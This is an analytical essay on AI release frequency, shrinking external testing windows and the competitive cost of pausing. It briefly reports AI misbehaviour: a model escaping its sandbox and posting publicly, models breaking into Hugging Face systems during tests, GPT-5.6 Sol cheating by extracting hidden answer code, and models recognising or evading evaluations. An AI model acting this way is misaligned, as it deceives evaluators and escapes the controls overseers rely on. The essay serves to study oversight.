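Frequent releases could also make each model easier to test. If a new model differs only slightly from the last one, evaluators already know most of what it does and can focus on what changed. If they miss something, the developer can fix it in the next version a few weeks later. A company that releases one large update a year has to test many changes at once, and its users wait longer for fixes.

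OpenAI has built much of its approach on this idea, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. In the first, powerful AI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it first withheld GPT-2. In the second, progress is continuous, and a developer learns how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. On this second view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

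OpenAI attaches conditions to this. It still tests before release, and it accepts that lessons from earlier models may not carry over to new ones. If the risks became unacceptable, it says it might confine a model to controlled settings or trusted users. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* went further, saying that the balance of benefits and harms could shift enough to significantly change the company's plans for continuous deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation, thought the newer document put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that it subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That is a serious problem if collecting the evidence takes longer than the testing window.

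OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is good evidence that real use reveals things tests miss. Staff noticed the unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use, and the company suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. This is OpenAI's own account, and it supports a cautious form of iterative deployment with few users, close monitoring and a working off switch, which is a different practice from making a new public release every few weeks.

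### What happened when Firefox sped up

Software companies have tried frequent releases for much longer than AI developers have. In March 2011, Mozilla began to shorten the time between major versions of its Firefox web browser from about a year to six weeks. Mozilla claimed at the time that "small, frequent releases improve quality, too". *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) tested this by comparing the last two versions from the slow schedule with the first five from the fast one.

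They found no significant difference in the number of bugs reported after release, once they adjusted for how long each version was current. The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to six. Users also moved to new versions sooner, so fixes reached more of them. After Firefox 4 came out, it took nine weeks for crash reports from the previous version to fall below half of the total. For later versions on the fast schedule, it took as little as three weeks.

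Other results were worse. Developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing, and the browser ran for less time before it crashed. Khomh and colleagues suspect that reports came in faster than staff could sort them. The average number of bugs reported during testing was about four times as high, although the median barely changed. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (2021) reports a later finding that 98% of fixed issues in the fast-releasing Firefox missed at least one release before reaching users. Missing a release is less of a problem when the next one is six weeks away than when it is a year away, but users can still be left waiting for a fix that developers have already finished.

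Firefox also shows that a company can release more often without shortening its tests to match. Mozilla released a new version every six weeks but tested each one for about 18 weeks, because it tested several versions at once. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, with roughly 100,000, one million and ten million users, before everyone got it. An AI developer with enough evaluators and computing power could also release models rapidly while testing each one for a long time.

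The comparison with Firefox deserves only limited weight. Khomh and colleagues studied one browser, seven major versions and only the bugs that people had linked to crashes. With so few versions, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that quality stayed the same. Firefox also reported its crashes automatically, while a model that helps with a crime produces no crash to report. A browser crash mostly harms the user, but a crime can harm other people. Nobody can make every user of an open-weight model switch to a repaired version, and even a perfect repair can't undo an attack that has already happened.

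### When a new model is different enough to test again

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, had a numerical rule for deciding when a step was small. The rule used effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post critical of later changes, quotes the original commitment to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch other improvements. Anthropic admitted at the time that its system of safety levels involved some "building the airplane while flying it", because it would have to act on parts of the policy before it could specify others.

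The rule made sense because it focused limited testing time on the models that had changed most, but it was hard to know what a fourfold increase meant for risk. Anthropic had also tried to put a number on its safety margin by promising a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. It later conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. The company thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving smoothly.

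The rules became looser as releases became more frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of a model if its effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months of other improvements had built up, since the last one. Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", although a senior official could still order it. By July 2026, Anthropic was publishing a general risk report every three to six months instead of with each release. It promised additional analysis when it judged a new public model to be significantly more capable, and similar analysis for some models it used only internally. Such a policy is much easier to follow for a company that releases models often, but it relies on the company to notice which increases in capability are large.

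### Why small steps can still use up the margin

If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, it could increase effective compute by 30% every time and never reach a fourfold trigger, even though its sixth new model would have almost five times as much as the model it started from. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing new models with the last one it had fully assessed, but it could still release five such models before the trigger applied. OpenAI held first place on Epoch AI's index for 180 days with four successive models. Under a rule like Anthropic's, one full assessment could have covered all four if the gains between them were small enough.

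Splitting testing across releases can expose users to a behaviour before testers find it. In the worked example, suppose the 1-in-1,000 behaviour enters with the first of three releases and stays in the next two, and each release gets five days of testing. By the end of the third round, testers have a 95% chance of having seen it, the same as after a single 15-day test. But there is a 37% chance that the first release reaches the public before testers have seen the behaviour, and a 14% chance that the second does too. If each release instead introduces a new, equally rare behaviour, the chance of catching all three before release is only 25%.

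Some of the work in an evaluation also stays the same however little the model has changed. Testers have to get access, set up their tools, find out how to get the best performance from the model, check its safeguards and write up the results. If this takes eight working days per release, and a year's changes need another 60 days of testing in total however the company divides them, then four releases need 92 days of work and 12 releases need 156. A team with 120 days available can comfortably cover the first schedule but only 77% of the second. The team then does less useful testing than it needs to, even though nobody has shortened a test on purpose.

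Real costs can be higher. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had received a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Outside testers often share one connection to a model with a usage limit, so extra staff may not help. Companies can spread some of these costs by reusing and automating tests, which makes small releases cheaper to check. The savings shrink when models become too capable for the old tests or learn to recognise them.

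Quick repair after release also does nothing about harm that happens before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a capable model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox and posted work on a public website, the company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used its contents.

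Harm before release also weakens the compression argument, which focuses on the pressure to launch. If a company postpones a release by a month but keeps running the model internally, its staff and systems, and anyone the model can reach from them, are just as exposed. If the tests are dangerous, longer testing can add to the risk unless the sandbox is secure. Evaluators would then need time with a model during training and before wide internal use, when customers have not yet seen it and rivals may not know it exists.

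## Whether testing time has in fact shrunk

A developer may have good reason to cut testing and still not do it. The evidence that developers have cut it comes from two news reports with mostly unnamed sources and from dates in technical documents. The dates partly support the news reports. They show that outside evaluators now usually get between a few days and three weeks with a new model, but not that this time has kept falling.

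### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Shortly before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had given its staff and outside groups only days to assess a new model. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the newspaper's main comparison, that GPT-4 had six months of testing and o3 had days. A current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have been getting more cautious.

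Some of the complaints concerned what OpenAI tested. Evaluators often tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a result from a checkpoint may not hold for the released model. OpenAI had also committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models (training them further on chosen data) to find out how dangerous someone could make them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

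OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that the company followed best practices and documented them openly. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In these outlets' reports, OpenAI did not deny that testing had become faster.

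Testing has probably become shorter since GPT-4, but the difference between "six months" and "days" is a poor measure of how much. Six months may describe a whole testing programme, while "days" describes how long individual testers had with a nearly finished model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release, but its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests) doesn't state how long any of them had access.

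### The published testing windows

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) can be used to check part of the newspaper's story. It lists 15 days for testing by the evaluation group METR, while METR's own report lists three weeks. Both are at least twice the seven days METR had with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. The newspaper's sources could still be right, because OpenAI doesn't state how long its own staff or the other outside groups had. The card also partly supports the complaint about checkpoints, because METR tested earlier checkpoints. However, OpenAI writes that outside assessors also received the final candidates.

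In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have raised the models' scores.

The table below shows only outside testing. Most of its entries come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. The compiler used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

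| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Not stated; recruiting began 7 months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 10 weeks before release, inferred from dates |
| o1-mini, o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 12 days, 6 days |
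| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI, US CAISI | 8 days, 1 week |
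| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AISI, US CAISI | 3 working days, 1 week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Government bodies and others | Not stated in the card's section on external testing |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's report |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | UK AISI and others | No length found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | None found | No length found |

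The window between first access and launch can be longer than the time available for testing. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch but indicated that it had less time than that to test. Developers and evaluators also choose whether to publish the length of a window. Evaluators may be more likely to mention time when they had too little, which would make the table too pessimistic, while developers may prefer to leave out short windows, which would make it too optimistic.

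The testing windows are short by existing standards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Since September 2024, only GPT-5's window comes close, and only if METR kept its access until release day. Public documents don't make clear whether it did.

### A fall since GPT-4, but no steady decline

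The fairest way to look for a trend is to track one evaluator's time with one developer's models, and two such comparisons give different results. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from between six and 12 days in September 2024 to about three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks that November. UK AISI had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Three models in just over four months are too few to establish a trend, though three working days is very short.

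Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks", though they acknowledge that some recent evaluations had longer. The table fits that description well, but not the claim that each new model gets less time than the last.

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks. They may have been describing a further decline in testing time, but Axios doesn't say which models they meant or how many testers complained. The table's most recent stated testing time is SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so it has none for models released around the time of the complaint or later.

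In two recent cases, evaluators couldn't finish important testing. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time, and Anthropic released the model without one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might suit a minor update to an existing model, but Apollo evidently didn't think its existing tests were enough for this one.

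The other case is GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in only six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that outside testers had confirmed the repair. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. Transformer doesn't explain why, so the problem may have been access instead of time. Either way, testing is less useful if it ends before the final safeguards are ready.

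Even if testing time stays the same, testing could become less thorough as models improve. METR estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. A little over a year later, its lowest central estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. METR used a different version of its test suite for the newer estimate and doesn't consider it robust. But testers clearly have to set longer tasks than they did in 2025, and those generally take longer to run and check.

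### More testing inside the companies

Outside testing is a small part of the total, and developers' accounts of their own testing suggest that it has not shrunk. OpenAI describes the period before the general release of GPT-5.6 as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with both human attempts to break the safeguards and large-scale automated tests. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, makes a similar claim about testing the safeguards and adds that the work would continue during a limited preview. Neither statement gives a number of days. "Extensive" could mean more tests in the same time, and testing during a preview means that some customers already have the model.

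Some of the new testing comes before staff can use a model, which matters because several harmful incidents have happened inside companies or during tests. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for signs that the model might act against its developer's wishes, before making Claude Mythos Preview widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. The company had never held such a review before internal use, so this added testing time, although one day seems very short for a model Anthropic considered an unusually large step up.

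OpenAI went further with its next flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could widely use the model for coding. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after training finished, so it had at least some time for new work between training and release. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the restricted period in its account of these controls.

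Developers have also held models back. OpenAI delayed Astra's release earlier in 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic says its safety policy did not require this restriction. Both companies also paused some of their work in 2026 after safety incidents.

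These delays show that a developer near the front of the race can choose to wait. They are weaker evidence that testing in general has become longer, because both companies were reacting to particular dangers they had already found. Testing time matters most for the dangers nobody has found yet. Anthropic reports that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It might have missed them on a shorter schedule.

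Greater effort inside a company also can't replace outside testing, because the company still judges its own work. Internal testing can increase while outside testing decreases, or the reverse. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving UK AISI access beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing a Financial Times report, says this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had said a year earlier that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack.

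It is too early to call this a new policy. UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra around the same time, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggests that withholding one model may have been a single decision. But a list of testing windows includes only evaluators who got one, so it omits any institute whose testing time fell to zero.

### Whether competition is the cause

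The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Testers know how much time they had, and some may also know why, but these sources were describing one company in one period.

The table allows a rough check of whether rivals' progress shortens testing. If it does, METR should have had less time when OpenAI was behind than when it was ahead. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was behind Anthropic when METR tested the o1 models for six to 12 days, and behind Google when OpenAI released o3 after METR had tested it for at least 15 days. OpenAI was ahead when METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, and when OpenAI released GPT-5 after three weeks of testing by METR. These testing times show no such pattern. Anthropic was behind whenever it released a model with a stated testing window, and those windows were all about a week or less. Companies that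 are behind may hurry, or Anthropic may just arrange outside testing differently.

Competition explains the loss of six-month testing better than it explains one-week testing windows. At the frontier's recent pace, a finished model held back for six months would be released about 7 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, nearly as far behind as the best open-weight models. Giving evaluators four weeks instead of one would set the model back less than a point. If developers refuse the three extra weeks because of competition, they must care a great deal about small differences in rank or timing.

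Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, gave Axios a different explanation. Companies let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but relies on companies for access and free use of their models (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). An evaluator in that position can ask for more testing time but can't insist on it. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

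Because access is voluntary, a company can offer evaluators very little time, and Charnock and colleagues describe some ordinary reasons it might want to. Longer evaluations take up the time of the employees who supervise them, and deeper access increases the risk that trade secrets or ways around the safeguards will leak. Longer evaluations can also interfere with release schedules, and competition makes this problem worse. A company with no rivals would still have the first two problems, but it could more easily move the release date.

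Limited computing power can make a testing window too short even if its length stays the same, especially since larger tests need ever more computing power, according to Axios. If a usage cap halves the number of tests a team can run each day, the same work takes twice as many days. Competition may contribute to the shortage, since developers need the same chips to serve customers and train the next model, but the shortage would make testing harder even if nobody were in a hurry.

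Automation, however, lets developers run more tests in the same amount of time. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which would take about nine months at 200 runs a day. OpenAI's argument that a short period can now cover more ground is therefore convincing for tests that already exist, but much less convincing for tests that someone still has to invent. Apollo lacked the time to invent such tests for Claude Opus 4.6.

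Sometimes the main problem is the model's behaviour rather than a lack of time. METR had both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without its usual safeguards, as well as the model's raw chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering). METR still couldn't get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of about 11 hours counts cheating as failure; counting it as success raises the figure to over 270 hours. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and another week with the same tests would probably have produced more cheating.

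Testing can also reveal less when a model recognises the tests. Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if Astra behaved well in every test it recognised, 15 days of testing would reveal only about as much as nine days of tests it didn't recognise. METR also worries that a future model showing much less bad behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think any amount of testing just before release could settle whether it had, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

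## The argument that transient leads make a short pause cheap

Evaluators can have more time with a model only if its developer is willing to wait. If leads are transient, the developer should give up little by waiting a few weeks, because it would soon have lost the lead anyway and can later win it back.

### What has to be true

The argument assumes four things. A developer that loses the lead can regain it. While it pauses, it keeps the staff, chips, money and customers it needs to catch up. Nobody gains a lasting advantage during the pause. A few weeks is too little time for rivals to pull far ahead.

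These can fail separately. A company might regain the top score on every benchmark without winning back the customers who left. Or it might keep all its customers through the pause, but a rival's AI might have begun improving itself too quickly to overtake.

People who write about AI races mostly leave this argument implicit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comes close to making it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to make its rivals adopt them. Mowshowitz points out that a company can do this from second or joint first place, and says Amodei admits as much. If so, a safety-minded company needs first place less than it may think. But Mowshowitz is discussing influence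 over rivals, and a company can keep that influence while losing a great deal of money.

The opposing view is easier to find. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that slowing down would make AI safer.

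### Putting a price on a pause

A simple formula separates the temporary cost of a pause from the lasting one:

cost of a pause = w·v + q·K

Here w is the number of weeks in the lead that the developer loses by pausing, and v is the value of each of those weeks to the developer. q is the chance that the pause makes it forfeit a lasting advantage, and K is the value of that advantage.

Suppose a developer that pauses loses two weeks in the lead, each worth $100 million, and a lasting advantage would be worth $50 billion. These figures are invented. The table shows how the total depends on q.

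| Chance of forfeiting a lasting advantage (q) | Temporary cost (w·v) | Lasting cost (q·K) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| 0.4% | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $2.5 billion | $2.7 billion |

If a pause has more than a 0.4% chance of causing a permanent loss, that chance accounts for most of the pause's expected harm. The argument that a short pause does little harm therefore depends mainly on the chance being tiny.

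The weekly value of $100 million is plausible. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's stock market prospectus. That is about $1.3 billion a week, so $100 million would mean that being first accounts for about 8% of sales. The $50 billion value for a lasting lead may be far too low. Reports before the listing put Anthropic's expected value between $1 trillion and $2 trillion. If a lasting lead were worth $1 trillion, even a 0.1% chance of losing it would have an expected cost of $1 billion, five times the cost of the two lost weeks.

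Past lead changes are a poor guide to q. On Epoch AI's index, the lead passed between companies nine times without locking in. If each change had carried a 5% chance of lock-in, there would still have been a 63% chance of seeing none. The record therefore fits the low-q and high-q cases in the table about equally well.

The time a lab loses in the lead also need not match the length of its pause. If OpenAI had paused releases in the summer of 2025, it might have lost no time in the lead, since o3 alone would have kept it there until Gemini 3 Pro arrived. Gemini 3 Pro led for only 23 days, so Google would probably have lost that entire lead with a four-week delay.

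A company that never makes up two lost weeks will also release every later model two weeks late. If it takes the lead six times, the delays add up to 12 weeks, or $1.2 billion at the invented rate. The company avoids these repeated losses only if it can work faster after the pause or keep some of its research going during it.

### Short leads cut both ways

Shorter leads can make the temporary loss from a pause worse, though some people cite them as a reason a developer would lose little by pausing. A model that would lead for seven weeks, the median on Epoch AI's index, loses 29% of its time at the top if its release slips by two weeks and the rival that overtakes it still arrives on the same day. With a 28-week lead, like OpenAI's from September 2024, a developer would lose only 7%.

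Whether that matters depends on how the value of a lead builds up over time. If it grows by a steady $100 million a week, losing two weeks costs $200 million whether the lead lasts seven weeks or 28. But much of the value may come from a burst of publicity and new contracts after each launch. Suppose a lead is worth $700 million however long it lasts. Each week is then worth an average of $100 million in a seven-week lead and $25 million in a 28-week lead, so losing two weeks costs $200 million in the shorter lead, four times the $50 million it costs in the longer one.

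In both cases, a pause does less lasting harm to a developer's position because the developer's lead would have ended anyway, whether after seven weeks or 28. This part of the argument holds because leads end and can return, and how quickly they end matters much less.

### Whether customers come back

Customers do change suppliers, but rankings seem to influence them less than either side of the argument assumes. Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to businesses, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI held the top score on Epoch AI's index throughout that month.

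The mismatch was reversed in the summer. Fable 5 had the top score from June until at least the start of September, yet Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because Anthropic's models had lost ground to its rivals' in practice. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Holding first place on an index may therefore be worth little, while falling behind in what customers actually use can be expensive. A pause to fix a model's safeguards leaves the existing products on sale, so it mostly risks the index lead.

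Sales do depend heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. That is a strong reason not to pause for half a year, though some of those customers would presumably have stayed with the older models. But it is little help in estimating the cost of a two-week pause.

A company can win customers back more easily when it is easy for them to switch. On the developer platform Vercel, open models went from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August, although Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending. Larger businesses can find it harder to switch. In a Zapier poll cited in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), 47% of enterprises said they would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut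 off its service. Anthropic briefly switched off its top models that summer to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. Jan Karstens, a technology chief quoted by ITPro, said teams that had planned for such a loss "barely noticed" and everyone else had to scramble.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs don't fade in the same way. The half-life seems long compared with a median of seven weeks, but the switching costs matter. Because of them, a paused developer keeps most of the customers who have built its model into their systems, but it will struggle to win back any new customer that a rival signs up during the pause.

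In a fast-growing market, those new customers may matter more than the old ones. A group of customers that spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Growth like that can't last long, but while it does, a small contract lost in one fortnight could have become a large one a year later. Some of the lasting cost is therefore ordinary lost business, which doesn't depend on anyone winning the race.

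### Keeping the means to catch up

A developer also needs money to catch up, and investors may be less patient than customers. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify enormous valuations by steadily improving their models. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, which developers will have to turn into profits.

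Anthropic's listing is evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, as the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches notes, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares a few weeks later. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's account, so it could afford to wait. A developer that had to raise money during its pause would have less room to delay.

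Pausing doesn't reduce what a company owes, however. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whether or not it trains anything on them. A pause wastes less of that money if the chips can be used for other work, such as serving customers or running safety tests, for which outside evaluators often complain that they have too little computing power.

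Amodei's account of recruitment conflicts with Rodriguez's warning about losing researchers. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a responsible practice to seem a good fit. A pause could attract cautious researchers and put off those who want to work on the biggest models. Neither Amodei nor Rodriguez gives figures, but few people change jobs over a two-week delay.

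A company can also continue some of its research during a pause. Anthropic did so when it delayed its next model, and Amodei expects the smaller-scale work to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A much longer delay early in Anthropic's history did not stop it from reaching the front. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude 3 Opus took the top score early in 2024. This is one case, from a time when much less money was at stake. OpenAI's ChatGPT also reached the public before Claude did, and nobody knows how many consumers Anthropic would have won by releasing first.

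### When AI does the research

The premise that nothing lasting happens during a pause is the most likely to fail. Rodriguez accepts that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would get about a month ahead. But if a rival's AI could do all AI research, thousands of copies could work around the clock and make several months' progress in that month, and the gap would keep growing.

Whether the gap left by a pause grows depends on how one measures it. Suppose two equally advanced companies both improve faster as their models get better, and one pauses for six weeks. When it resumes, it follows the path its rival took six weeks earlier. Measured in time, the gap stays at six weeks, however fast the two companies improve.

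A six-week lead becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, six weeks are worth 1.6 points. At four times that pace they would be worth about 6.5, not far short of the 8 points between the frontier and the best open-weight models. The lead changes hands today partly because some new models turn out a little better than the trend and others a little worse. That variation can easily overturn a gap of 1.6 points but would rarely overturn one of 6.5, unless the variation grew as well. So a six-week lead could become lasting without getting any longer. It would get longer if the leader used its better model to secure something its rivals couldn't copy, such as most of the available chips.

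Some evidence suggests that this feedback has started. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, as Tech Trenches reports. OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. Everyone at the frontier uses AI for research and they may all speed up together, so this is not lock-in. But more progress now happens in six weeks than it did a year ago.

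Developers' expectations matter here as much as the evidence. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that believes this will estimate q at well above 0.1%, even though the public rankings have shown no sign of lock-in.

### Six weeks in a close race

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models. He called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He added that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI, *Anthropic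 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Amodei also starts from how close the race is, but concludes that a short pause is a serious disadvantage. A six-week pause uses up half of a three-month lead, and between companies that are level it decides who is first. But a company that is only six weeks behind is also well placed to catch up. A developer can judge from the closeness of the race how likely it is to lose first place, but not what first place is worth or how long it will take to regain. How much a pause hurts a developer depends on both.

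Amodei is probably right on the narrower point. The frontier gains 1.6 points in six weeks, which is more than the gap between the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in September 2026. He also had reasons to make the delay sound like a serious setback, since he was presenting it as a sacrifice and asking Congress to slow down his rivals too. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts.

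### Whether safety work needs a long lead

Another objection is that even if a developer loses little by pausing briefly, the pause also achieves little, because only a developer with a long lead has time to spend on safety. This result is built into Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which the leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is. Similarly, Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos.

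Much of the case for slowing American developers depends on their lead over China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks the West could follow Amodei's proposals without losing its dominance, because China is too far behind. Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

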